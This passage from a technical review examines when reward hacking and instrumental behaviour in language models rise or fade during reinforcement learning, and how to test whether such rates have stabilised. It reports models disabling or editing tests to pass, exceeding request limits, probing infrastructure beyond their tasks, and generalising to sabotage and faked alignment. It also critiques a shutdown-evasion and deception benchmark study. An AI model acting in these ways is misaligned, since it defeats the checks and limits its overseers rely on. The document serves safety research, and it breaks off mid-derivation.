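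Earlier training can determine whether such a rise happens. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and can edit both. The training reward depends on whether the test passes, while a separate check, hidden from the model, determines whether the answer is right. Any answer that passes the test but fails the hidden check is a hack.

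Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI model. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and about 1.2% of these were hacks. The fine-tuned models began reinforcement learning with hacking rates near zero, but most learned to hack within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B had hacking rates above 96% in the final evaluation. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, and two smaller models, Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, stayed below 20%. Fine-tuning on a small share of hacks thus made a late rise in hacking much more likely but did not guarantee one.

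The fine-tuning examples also influenced which hack a model ended up using. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number to one it could reach. This fits the growth calculation, in which training amplifies whichever rewarded method the model already samples.

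Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, to separate the effect of the share of hacks from that of dataset size. Hacking rose most slowly in the versions trained on 5% hacks. For Llama3.2-3B, all three versions eventually reached about 80%, so the share of hacks changed only when hacking set in. For Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the 5% versions levelled off at about 19% and 40%, while the others reached 45–52%. The converged rates may differ, or the 5% versions may have needed longer training to catch up. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because Llama3.2-3B stayed below 20% after fine-tuning on the 1.2% dataset but reached about 80% after the 5% one, though the datasets also differed in size.

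### Violations that do useful work

The behaviours described so far earned reward by corrupting a test. A late rise can also occur when the reward measures useful work correctly but ignores the rules for doing it. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, gave Qwen3.5-4B tasks that it could complete within clearly stated rules, but breaking the rules earned more reward. In one family of tasks, the model had to complete computing jobs with a limited number of requests to an outside service. Its tools did not enforce the limit, and extra requests got more work done.

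On nine of these tasks, the model never exceeded the allowance in 36 attempts before training, but did so in 32 of 36 after training with GRPO. Shen chose these nine tasks because they had no earlier violations, so chance alone would probably produce a small increase, but nothing near this size. The starting rate was probably low rather than zero, because a model with a true rate of several percent could still show no violations in 36 attempts. Across a wider set of these tasks, the untrained model made profitable violations in 12.5% of attempts.

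Shen also varied the share of training tasks that rewarded rule-breaking. After the same amount of training, a model trained with 25% such tasks made profitable violations in 18.8% of test attempts, compared with 81.3% for a model trained only on such tasks. With further training, to 128 updates, the first model reached 97.9%, while the second ended at 95.8%. Mixing in ordinary tasks had mostly delayed the violations on this kind of task, although it would have looked like an effective safeguard at the earlier checkpoint.

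Companies rarely publish such curves for their most capable models. In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI gave a partial example from a training run that contributed to an internal research model. Over part of the run, the model increasingly probed computing infrastructure outside the bounds of its tasks. Some of this probing led to successful results and earned positive reward, which can reinforce it. OpenAI found the trend afterwards by reviewing the model's written reasoning. The curve covers only part of training, so it does not show whether the rate later levelled off or fell.

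### Misconduct that rises along with hacking

Some behaviours may appear late even though training never rewards them. In a study published in November 2025, Anthropic taught a model about several hacks, through either synthetic documents or the prompt, and then trained it on real coding environments from its production reinforcement learning. As the model learned to hack, its rate of broader misconduct also rose. It became more willing to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious people and fake agreement with its developers' aims, none of which the coding tasks rewarded.

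Experiments with open models have found weaker or less consistent effects. One group of researchers repeated the procedure with Olmo 3 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models of 20 and 120 billion. When the prompt described the hacks but asked the models not to use them, all four learned to hack under most of the settings tried. Even the runs with the most misconduct averaged a rate of only about 4–6% across the tests.

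When the knowledge came from synthetic documents instead, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The two runs of the smaller Olmo model had average misconduct rates of 12.8% and 10.0%. Much of this came from a single test involving framing a colleague, where the rates were 65% and 39%. A comparison model trained without working hacks also drifted towards misconduct, so hacking may not explain the whole increase.

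In a further experiment, GPT-OSS-120B and another large open model, Kimi K2.5, were trained on a more varied set of hackable coding tasks, without synthetic documents. Both learned many kinds of hacks and used some of them in unfamiliar environments. But their rates of misconduct stayed near zero on the six misconduct tests from Anthropic's study, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. Hacking can therefore increase without wider misconduct. These experiments differed in their models, tasks and preparation, so they do not identify which difference mattered.

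Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a simple case in which training on one behaviour also produces another. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to answer as one of two characters. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. Apart from their labels, the questions were identical, and the model played each character about half the time.

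The researchers then used GRPO to reward correct answers to questions labelled A. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, even though training included no B questions. The refusals spread because the character that refused also earned more reward on A. A tester who looked only at tasks like those in training would have seen steady improvement.

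Barzdukas and colleagues also proved that, in an idealised version of this setup, the ordinary policy gradient favours the more common of two equally rewarded characters, as GRPO does in the model of Rad and colleagues. A model might similarly have one tendency to hack that comes with wider misconduct and another that does not. Both would earn the same reward on coding tasks, and earlier training could decide which becomes dominant. That would fit the mixed results with open models, but those experiments did not test it.

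## Sixteen checkpoints of one language model

In October 2026, Alparslan and colleagues tested 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think on the same scenarios. Their study is the most direct test so far of whether undesired behaviour in a language model rises early in training and declines later. They reported both the rise and the decline, but their data support the decline much better.

The behaviour they studied is *instrumental*, meaning that it would help an AI system with almost any goal. A system cannot finish a task after someone has switched it off, so avoiding shutdown would help it whether its task is to run a school budget or design a drug. Gathering resources, making copies of itself and hiding its actions from people who might object are similarly useful. According to the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, capable agents with very different goals will tend to adopt these means. Not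 all philosophers accept this. J. Dmitri Gallow, for example, argues that agents with different goals may also pursue different means. If the thesis applies to language models, reinforcement learning is a natural place to look for such behaviour, because that stage trains the model towards an explicit objective.

### What InstrumentalEval measures

In 2025, He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval, a benchmark to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It has 76 written scenarios in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. In one scenario, the model is organising a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend, and it has to explain how it would handle them, including any steps that people might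 not notice at once. In another, the model manages a team of three, and one member falls ill on the first day. It has to write that day's report for a boss who may replace the model if the project looks likely to fail. The model only writes text, so the benchmark cannot measure what it would do with real access to a computer system.

Another language model, GPT-4o, acted as the *judge*. It gave each answer a score z between 0 and 1 for how clearly the answer showed instrumental behaviour. The reported rate is the share of answers with a score of at least 0.5:

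$$\text{rate}=\frac{1}{76}\sum_{i=1}^{76}\mathbf{1}[z_i\ge 0.5]$$

A rate based on a threshold can make a change look larger than it does in the scores. Between supervised fine-tuning and release, the rate fell by about half, but the mean score fell by about a quarter.

The wording of the prompt has a very large effect on this benchmark. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added a short instruction to the end of each scenario. Qwen3-30B Instruct behaved instrumentally in 81.7% of its answers when the instruction stressed finishing the task without interruption, and in 2.8% when it forbade deception and resistance to shutdown. Alparslan and colleagues used the same scenarios and system prompt at every checkpoint, so wording cannot explain why their rates changed between checkpoints, but the absolute rates apply only to the wording they used.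 Hoscilowicz also advises against interpreting differences of a few percentage points on such a small test.

### The trajectory

| Checkpoint | Items at 0.5 or above | Rate | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19 | 25.0% | 0.303 |
| Preference training | 29 | 38.2% | 0.387 |
| RL step 50 | 29 | 38.2% | 0.368 |
| RL step 75 | 31 | 40.8% | 0.396 |
| RL step 100 | 28 | 36.8% | 0.366 |
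| RL step 125 | 27 | 35.5% | 0.372 |
| RL step 175 | 26 | 34.2% | 0.376 |
| RL step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 0.420 |
| RL step 275 | 29 | 38.2% | 0.388 |
| RL step 350 | 28 | 36.8% | 0.389 |
| RL step 450 | 27 | 35.5% | 0.364 |
| RL step 600 | 24 | 31.6% | 0.339 |
| RL step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 0.287 |
| RL step 1,050 | 14 | 18.4% | 0.272 |
| RL step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% | 0.255 |
| Release | 9 | 11.8% | 0.224 |

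Comparing only the fine-tuned and released models would have shown that the rate halved, but not that it stayed in the high thirties for much of the reinforcement learning. A team that stopped at step 450 would have released a model with a rate of 35.5%. Preference training had first raised the rate, so the comparison would also have shown a fall of 13 percentage points, when the fall during reinforcement learning was 26.

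Two checkpoints with similar rates can also behave differently on individual items. At step 800 the rate was close to that of the fine-tuned model, but GPT-4o's classification had changed on 22 of the 76 items. Twelve changed from instrumental to not instrumental, and ten changed the other way.

### Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning

*Model Card for Olmo 3 Think*, from the model's developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), confirms that reinforcement learning began from the preference-trained checkpoint. The starting rate was therefore 38.2%, not the fine-tuned checkpoint's 25.0%. The number of instrumental answers rose by 16 between fine-tuning and step 200, with ten added during preference training and six during reinforcement learning.

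Six items are weak evidence of a spike. The 95% intervals run from 27.6% to 48.7% at the start of reinforcement learning and from 34.2% to 57.9% at step 200. A paired test, which counts the items that changed in each direction, could still find a difference despite the overlap, but Alparslan and colleagues published those counts only for comparisons with the fine-tuned model, where between 16 and 31 items changed. If 16 items changed between the start of reinforcement learning and step 200, 11 towards instrumental behaviour and 5 away from it, the exact two-sided p-value would be 0.21. With 30 changes and the same net increase of six, it would be 0.36. Step 200 also has the highest rate of 13 intermediate checkpoints, and the highest of many noisy readings is usually an overestimate.

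The neighbouring checkpoints do not suggest a peak either. The rate was 34.2% at step 175 and 38.2% at step 275. The nine checkpoints from step 50 to step 450 average 38.0%, almost exactly the rate at the start of reinforcement learning. The simplest description of this stage is a plateau of about 450 steps, followed by a decline.

Alparslan and colleagues also fitted two straight lines that meet at step 200, and found a statistically significant decline after it. But they placed the breakpoint at the observed peak, which makes a rise before it and a fall after it likely even in data that only fluctuate. A plateau followed by a decline would also give a significant second slope. The published coefficients match neither the rates nor the mean scores. They imply values of about 20 at step 200 and 7 at step 1,375, whereas the rates were 46% and 17% and the mean scores 0.42 and 0.26.

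The rise during preference training has somewhat better support. Eighteen items became instrumental and eight stopped being so, which gives a two-sided p of about 0.08. Every checkpoint up to step 600 was also above the fine-tuned model. These later readings add less evidence than the same number of independent readings would, because the checkpoints all descend from the same preference-trained model and are all compared with the same single measurement of the fine-tuned model.

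Other tests of Olmo 3 give conflicting results on preference training. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured how often 12 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. Preference training raised the rate in both the Think models and the Instruct models, which answer without long reasoning. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports that harmful answers to certain role-play prompts rose from 39.3% to 70.0% after preference training, but the researchers chose those prompts because they showed this behaviour. By contrast, in the developers' own tests, Ettinger and colleagues found that the Think model's average safety score improved at every stage, from 65.8 after fine-tuning to 67.7 after preference training and 70.7 at release.

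One possible but untested reason for a rise is how Ettinger and colleagues built the preference data. They paired answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one and trained Olmo to favour the larger model's. They did this to improve reasoning, but a model that learns to write fuller, more capable plans may also write fuller plans for getting round people.

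### The decline has better support

Between fine-tuning and release, 13 items stopped being instrumental and 3 became so. The exact two-sided p-value for this difference is about 0.02. Alparslan and colleagues also ran two paired tests on the scores, and report p-values of 0.009 and 0.02 in the body of their paper but 0.015 and 0.03 in the abstract. Both were one-sided tests for a fall, although the thesis under examination predicts a rise. Two-sided tests would roughly double these values, to between 0.02 and 0.06.

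The fall within reinforcement learning, from 29 items to 9, is even clearer. The study does not list the item-by-item changes for this comparison, but in the least favourable case, none of the 9 items at release were among the original 29. Then 29 items would have changed in one direction and 9 in the other, and the two-sided p would still be about 0.002. Chance variation between items is therefore a poor explanation for the fall, though a measurement fault could still have caused it.

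For the 32-billion-parameter model, Alparslan and colleagues tested only the two endpoints. The rate fell from 35.5% after fine-tuning to 22.4% at release, with 17 items ceasing to show the undesired behaviour and 7 starting to show it (two-sided p about 0.06). This suggests that the lower final rate is not specific to the smaller model, but it does not show how the rate changed between the endpoints.

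Latif and colleagues found a similar pattern on one of their two benchmarks. On SORRY-Bench, the unsafe rate of the 7-billion-parameter Think model was 8.9% after fine-tuning, rose with preference training, and fell to 7.6% after reinforcement learning. On AILuminate, the rate was 13.8% after fine-tuning and 15.3% after reinforcement learning. Whether the released model is safer than the fine-tuned checkpoint therefore depends on the behaviour and the test.

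The released model's 11.8% may not be a converged rate. Ettinger and colleagues kept the learning rate constant for all 1,400 steps, and the rate was still falling over the last four readings. After the larger model's first release, they extended its reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps, and its average safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. On one set of adversarial prompts, its refusal rate rose from 25.6% to 71.7% for harmful requests and from 0.3% to 7.7% for harmless ones. These are different behaviours from those in InstrumentalEval, but they suggest that the released model's rate may still have been changing when training stopped.

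### The trajectory depends on one judge

Alparslan and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, score the same answers. Its scores agreed with GPT-4o's on 68.8% of answers on average. Agreement was lowest at step 200 (55.3%) and highest at release (88.2%). The researchers suggest that the released model's answers are easier to classify consistently, and they advise caution about the absolute rates.

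The figures suggest that Gemini simply counted almost no answers as instrumental. At 10 of the 16 checkpoints, the agreement is exactly 100% minus GPT-4o's rate, and at the other six it differs from that by no more than three items. If Gemini counted no answers as instrumental at release, for example, the two models would agree on the 67 answers that GPT-4o also cleared and disagree on the other 9, which gives 88.2%. The average difference between the two models' scores is also nearly equal to GPT-4o's average score at every checkpoint, so Gemini's scores were probably close to zero throughout.

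Gemini may have applied a much stricter standard, or a program may have failed to read its scores and recorded zeros. In either case, its verdicts don't independently support a rise or a decline, and agreement is high at release because GPT-4o's rate is low there. Alparslan and colleagues recommend that people check a sample of the answers, which would show whether GPT-4o applied the same standard to early and late checkpoints.

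### Short answers from a model that reasons at length

OLMo-3-7B-Think writes out its reasoning before answering. During reinforcement learning, its attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens (word-pieces), with a limit of 32,768, which Ai2 also recommends to users. Alparslan and colleagues capped each response at 1,024 tokens. A scenario about a conference probably needs less reasoning than a hard mathematics problem, but many responses may still have ended before the model reached a decision. Alparslan and colleagues do not report how many responses reached the cap, so truncation remains a possible cause of the trajectory.

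Truncation could even produce the reported rise and fall. Ettinger and colleagues observed that the model's responses first became slightly shorter during reinforcement learning and then slowly grew longer. If the same happened on InstrumentalEval, GPT-4o would have received more completed plans early on and fewer later, so the measured rate could have risen and fallen without any change in the model's final decisions. Truncation could also raise the rate, because a model that considers deceiving someone and then rejects the idea might look worse if its text ends before the rejection. Counting the unfinished answers at each checkpoint would show how seriously to take either possibility.

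The study also used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Ai2 recommends sampling at a temperature of 0.6. Ettinger and colleagues found that their thinking models quickly degenerate at low temperatures. Degenerate output could lower the rate if it contains nothing for the judge to count.

Greedy decoding may not remove chance from a test in practice. Latif and colleagues twice ran greedy tests on the same versions of another model, VibeThinker-3B, with matching recorded settings. The unsafe rate of a version trained with GRPO was 3.0 points above the original model's in one test and 5.5 points below it in the other. They then based their main analysis on eight sampled answers per prompt. The 7.9-point rise in OLMo-3-7B-Think from the start of reinforcement learning to step 200 is based on one greedy answer per item.

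### Did the wording of the scenarios matter?

Some InstrumentalEval scenarios practically invite misconduct, and Alparslan and colleagues tested whether this explained the trajectory. They labelled 41 scenarios as harmful in tone and 35 as neutral, and also noted which ones served a social good or presented people as obstacles. The labels together explained about 15% of the variation in scores within a checkpoint. The estimated effect of a harmful tone was small and changed direction several times during training, with no steady trend. This is evidence against a simple wording effect, because the scenarios never changed and their wording could explain the trajectory only if it affected different checkpoints differently.

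Their second control is harder to interpret. They trained a simple classifier to predict from an item's 16 scores whether its tone was harmful, and its accuracy was 75%. They then used *iterative null-space projection*, which removes the pattern the classifier relied on, trains a new classifier, and repeats until accuracy is no better than chance. After four rounds, accuracy had fallen to 51%. The mean score was unchanged to three decimal places at all 16 checkpoints, and they concluded that wording did not drive the decline.

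The arithmetic alone may explain that result. Programs of this kind often subtract the averages from the data before projecting it. If this one did so and added them back afterwards, the averages would have stayed the same no matter what the projection removed. Reporting the trajectory separately for harmful and neutral scenarios would be a more direct check.

### Why reinforcement learning might have lowered the rate

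Alparslan and colleagues stress that the checkable rewards contain no incentive for power-seeking. This explains why the rate need not rise, but not why it fell.

They also suggest that training concentrated probability on kinds of reasoning the model already used, so instrumental answers, which were less common, became rarer still. But before reinforcement learning, the model's greedy answers were instrumental on 38% of the items. Greedy decoding already picks the most probable continuation, so making probable text more probable would hardly change these answers. Training must have changed which continuation the model ranked first, at least under the test conditions.

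Ettinger and colleagues found that the distance between the model and a reference model grew throughout the run, which had no penalty for drift. This is evidence against another suggestion, that training kept the two models close.

The instructions for the general chat grader covered helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity and detail, but did not mention honesty or safety. If the grader marked down scheming answers, it did so because of its own tendencies.

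Training in following precise instructions is another candidate. It accounted for about 29% of the reinforcement-learning prompts, and the model's score on IFEval, a test of this skill, rose from 75.9 to 88.2. Latif and colleagues tested models that Ai2 had trained by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests in SORRY-Bench. The rate was 10.3% after training on precise instructions, 35.1% after training on mathematics, and 55.7% after training on general prompts. Those models had no fine-tuning or preference training, so the same effect may not occur in OLMo-3-7B-Think, but the results show that the effect of reinforcement learning on safety can depend heavily on which tasks it rewards.

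### Runs that would settle the shape

The easiest next step is to sample more answers from the intermediate checkpoints, which requires no training because Ai2 has released them. Ten answers per item at the recommended settings would give 12,160 answers across the 16 checkpoints. Scoring them with two working judges, and having people score a sample, would show whether the decline still appears with better measurement. If step 200 still stood out from steps 175 and 275, the early spike would be much more credible. The test would also need new scenarios, because more samples per item would not make up for having only 76.

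All 13 intermediate checkpoints come from one training run, so even measuring them perfectly could not show whether another run would follow the same path. Ettinger and colleagues repeated the 7-billion-parameter run on faster infrastructure and obtained similar performance, so testing checkpoints from the repeat would provide a second trajectory. Several more runs from the same preference-trained model, each with a different seed, would show how much the timing and size of the changes vary between runs.

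Researchers could separate the effects of the two training stages by testing a run that skips preference training. Ettinger and colleagues trained such a model for 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, starting from the fine-tuned version. If its rate rose from 25% before falling, reinforcement learning could produce the whole pattern on its own. If the rate fell from the start, preference training would be the more likely cause of the earlier rise. Continuing the original run well beyond step 1,400 with the same tasks, rewards and learning rate would show whether 11.8% is close to the converged rate.

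## Tests that separate passing from stable behaviour

The seven tests below help show whether a rate of undesired behaviour has stopped changing, and are listed roughly in order of the resources they require. Failing any of them is a reason to treat the rate as transient, while passing all seven supports convergence only within a stated tolerance and window.

### 1. Freeze the checkpoint and turn exploration down

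This step is meant to separate what the policy has learned from what exploration adds. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to study safety filters, programs that replace an agent's unsafe actions with safe ones. They froze the network during every evaluation so that no update could change the policy partway through.

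With an epsilon-greedy agent, the tester measures the rate of undesired actions at several values of ε. Suppose the rate is 4.3% at ε = 0.1, 3.2% at 0.05, 2.2% at 0.01 and 2.0% at zero. These readings lie close to a straight line, so the policy contributes 2% and random moves contribute the rest. A curve would suggest that random moves carry the agent into situations where the policy itself behaves badly.

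Any safety filter should be switched off too, because agents that train with one may come to depend on it. Hamilton and colleagues tested all their agents with and without the filter for this reason. Switching off exploration gives misleading results if the policy needs exploration to function, as with the gridworld agent that waited at a wall for a random push.

For a language model, the tester compares sampled answers with greedy ones. Suppose a single token determines whether the model uses a trick, and the model uses it with probability 45% on every prompt. If training raises this to 55%, the sampled rate rises by 10 points, but the greedy rate jumps from 0 to 100%. If training instead lowers the probability to 5%, the sampled rate falls by 40 points while the greedy rate stays at zero.

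The gap between the sampled and greedy rates can also shrink because the model becomes more predictable. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO. Under the default settings, the model's entropy collapsed, and lower entropy was associated with less varied answers. Entropy also fell on prompts unlike those in training, though by less. If the sampled rate of a behaviour falls while the greedy rate stays at zero, the model may have become more predictable without changing which answer it prefers. Users see less of the behaviour, but a higher sampling temperature could bring some of it back.

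### 2. Use the same items at every checkpoint

A measured rate can change because the test happened to contain different questions. Fixed items remove that source of noise, and an interval shows how much uncertainty remains. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes that most question-and-answer tests of language models still come without one. For a measured rate $\hat p$ on n items, the 95% *Wilson interval* is

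$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) prefers this interval to the simpler textbook one because it stays accurate for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%.

| Measured rate | Interval with 76 items | Interval with 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
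| 5.3% | 2.1–12.8% | 4.1–6.9% |
| 25% | 16.6–35.8% | 22.4–27.8% |
| 50% | 39.0–61.0% | 46.9–53.1% |

When a test finds no cases, the *rule of three* gives a quick upper limit on the true rate. If that rate is p, the chance of finding no cases in n answers is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. No cases in 1,000 answers therefore still allows a rate of about 0.3%, and no cases in 76 allows 3.9%. At 0.3%, a service that handles a million requests a day would produce 3,000 undesired answers in that time. The rule assumes independent answers, so ten answers to each of 100 prompts are weaker evidence about new prompts than one answer to each of 1,000.

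To compare two checkpoints, the tester counts the items that changed. Let b be the number that stopped showing the behaviour and c the number that started. If nothing real has changed, each of these items was equally likely to go either way, so the exact two-sided p-value (capped at 1) is

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{k}\Big/2^{\,b+c}$$

This is *McNemar's test*. It excludes items with the same result at both checkpoints because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, they carry no information about a difference. When many items have changed, comparing $(|b-c|-1)^2/(b+c)$ with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom gives a good approximation. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, switches to this approximation at 25 changed items.

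A paired test can detect a change even when the separate confidence intervals overlap. The Wilson intervals for the fine-tuned and released OLMo models were 17–36% and 6–21%, yet the paired test gave a p-value of about 0.02. If the models answer each item several times, the tester can average the answers within each item and use a *sign-flip test*. This test randomly reverses the sign of each item's difference many times, then counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the real one.

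The usual mistake is making too many comparisons. Sixteen checkpoints form 120 pairs, and at the 5% level about six of those pairs would look significantly different even if the policy had never changed. The tester should choose which comparisons to make before seeing the results.

### 3. Repeat the run with different seeds

Adding test items makes the measurement of one trained model less noisy, but it does not reduce the variation between training runs. Hamilton and colleagues trained each combination of settings with 10 seeds and cite earlier work that recommends at least five, because researchers who report only one run can choose a favourable one.

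Suppose five runs end with rates of 2%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 41%. The mean is 10.4%, which is not close to any run's result. The standard deviation is 17 points, and the usual 95% interval for the mean extends from −11% to 32%. With so few runs, it is better to list all five results. It also helps to compare the spread with the test's sampling error, since five runs that differ by less than that error provide no evidence that the seed matters.

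The reasoning behind the rule of three also applies to whole runs. If none of five runs goes wrong, the share of runs that would go wrong could be as high as 45%. Ten clean runs lower that limit to 26%, and 59 lower it to 5%. Few developers can repeat an expensive run even five times, so they often have to test smaller models instead, although these may behave differently from large ones.

Repeating a run with different seeds also doesn't reveal the effect of anything all the runs share, such as their starting checkpoint. If the same reward can sustain either of two behaviours, five runs from one checkpoint may all converge to one behaviour while every run from another checkpoint converges to the other.

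### 4. Test for a remaining trend

A rate can stay within its tolerance and still be changing. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, so their readings are not independent. *5.4 The Batch Means Method*, a section of a simulation textbook, warns that ordinary confidence intervals are unsuitable for correlated data. A common remedy is to divide the readings into blocks long enough that the block averages are nearly independent.

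Suppose 30 readings give five block averages of 5.6%, 5.3%, 5.1%, 4.8% and 4.6%. They would pass a test that only requires them to lie within 1 percentage point of each other. But the rate is still falling. A straight line fitted to the averages drops by 0.25 points per block, and every average lies within 0.03 points of the line.

A *change-point fit* tests for a sudden shift instead. It fits one average before each possible break and another after it, then keeps the break that reduces the squared error most. Because this search finds a best break even in pure noise, the tester also runs it on many simulated flat series with similar noise and counts how often it reduces the error by at least as much as in the real series. Alparslan and colleagues fixed their break at the observed peak, and a search with simulated comparisons would have accounted for choosing the break from the data.

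Other fields also test for the end of a transient. In simulation, the early readings reflect an artificial start, such as an empty queue. *5.2 Statistical Analysis Techniques for Warmup Detection*, another section of the same textbook, gives an example in which the first 20 customers wait 0.68 time units on average, compared with 1.63 in the long run. Researchers discard this warm-up period, so they need a rule for where it ends.

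In *Welch's method*, the analyst averages the readings from at least five runs at each point in time, smooths the resulting curve and looks for where it levels off. The method assumes that every starting condition leads to the same long-run distribution. In reinforcement learning, half the runs may settle at 0% and the other half at 100%, in which case the average levels off at 50%, a rate that no run has. According to the textbook, different measures of one system can also settle at different speeds, as reward and behaviour can.

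*MSER* needs only one run. Franklin and White, in *Stationarity Tests and MSER-5*, explain that it chooses the number of early readings to drop, d, that minimises

$$\frac{S^2(d,n)}{n-d}$$

where $S^2(d,n)$ is the variance of the readings that remain out of n. With readings of 40, 20, 6, 3, 4, 3, 4 and 3, this value is 19.3 if the analyst keeps everything, 0.05 after dropping three readings and 0.06 after dropping four. The rule therefore drops three. (Analysts usually ignore cuts in the second half, where a few readings can agree by luck.)

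MSER assumes that the end of the run represents the steady state, but a safety tester needs to find out whether it does. If the run stopped during the honest phase of the test-rewriting experiment, MSER would discard the early hacking and treat the honest phase as permanent. Franklin and White also found that none of the rules they tested worked consistently well when the early readings oscillated. Wang and Glynn (2016), in *On the Marginal Standard Error Rule*, constructed two ordinary examples in which a version of MSER misjudged how long the transient lasted.

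The *Gelman–Rubin statistic*, $\hat R$, comes from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that draw samples from a probability distribution by taking random steps. It compares several runs, or chains, with N readings each:

$$\hat R=\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N}+\frac{V}{W}}$$

V is the variance of the chains' averages, and W is the average variance within a chain. Analysts usually split each chain in half first, so that a steady drift within a chain also raises V. In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) recommend running at least four chains from widely spread starting points and requiring an R-hat below 1.01. They also show that the traditional R-hat fails to flag chains with equal averages but different variances, and they propose a rank-based version that does.

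$\hat R$ should approach 1 if the process is *ergodic*, which means roughly that its long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it started. Reinforcement learning need not be ergodic. Suppose three runs settle at 3% and one at 40%, each with 20 readings that vary by about 1 point. $\hat R$ is then about 17, although all four runs may have finished changing. $\hat R$ can also be close to 1 before the runs have finished changing, if they all pass through the same temporary phase, as all five seeds did in the test-rewriting experiment. Vehtari and colleagues describe a similar failure in sampling, where chains first move towards the centre and spread out later.

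Another test monitors the network's parameters instead of its behaviour. *Convergence diagnostics for stochastic gradient descent with constant step size* (2017) builds on an idea of Pflug's. While training is moving towards an optimum, successive gradients tend to point the same way, so their inner product is positive on average. Once training only fluctuates around the optimum, each update tends to undo the last and the average turns negative. *On Convergence-Diagnostic based Step Sizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) describes how Pflug reduced the step size when this sign changed. But a trick that appears in one rollout in a million contributes almost nothing to the gradients, so this test could indicate that training has settled long before the trick spreads.

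### 5. Extend the run

The most direct way to test whether a rate would change with more training is to train for longer. The tasks, reward and learning rate must stay the same, and the optimiser should resume with its saved running averages, since resetting them can disturb the policy. Doubling the length of the training run is a reasonable default, and the growth formulas show which hidden behaviours this would expose.

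If a trick keeps a constant lead in reward, the replicator equation implies that doubling the length of the run takes its odds from $o_T$ to $o_T^2/o_0$, where $o_0$ and $o_T$ are its odds at the start and end of the original run. For example, a trick that started at one in a million and reached 0.3%, a rate that a test with 1,000 answers could just miss, would reach 90% by the end of the doubled run. A trick that started at the same rate but had only reached one in 100,000 would still be at one in 10,000 after the doubling, and nobody would notice it.

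If a rare trick is the only way to pass and its frequency has at least quadrupled during the original run, the GRPO formula of Rad and colleagues implies that the trick will appear in half of all rollouts before the run has doubled in length. Extending the run is therefore more informative under GRPO, as long as the model samples the trick often enough for its frequency to grow smoothly.

Extending a run can also introduce changes unrelated to convergence. For example, if the original run used each prompt once and the extension repeats them, the model may start memorising answers. When researchers cannot extend the run, they should report how long the rate was flat and claim no more than that.

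### 6. Compare the reward of rollouts with and without the behaviour

This step examines what makes the rate change, whereas the earlier steps describe its curve. It can reveal pressure for change while the rate is still flat.

Let s(y) be 1 if rollout y shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, so its share is $p_t=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[s]$. Let $\omega(y)=\pi_{t+1}(y)/\pi_t(y)$ be the factor by which one update changes the probability of that rollout. The new share is

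$$p_{t+1}=\sum_y \pi_{t+1}(y)\,s(y)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\omega s]$$

Probabilities add up to 1 before and after the update, so the average of ω is 1. Subtracting the old share therefore gives

$$p_{t+1}-p_t=\mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[s]=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives this result and identifies it as a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads under natural selection. The result is exact as long as the update does not make a previously impossible rollout possible.

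Now suppose the update multiplies each rollout's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\eta A}$, where A is its advantage and η a small step size. The average advantage is zero, so ω is about 1 + ηA, and to first order

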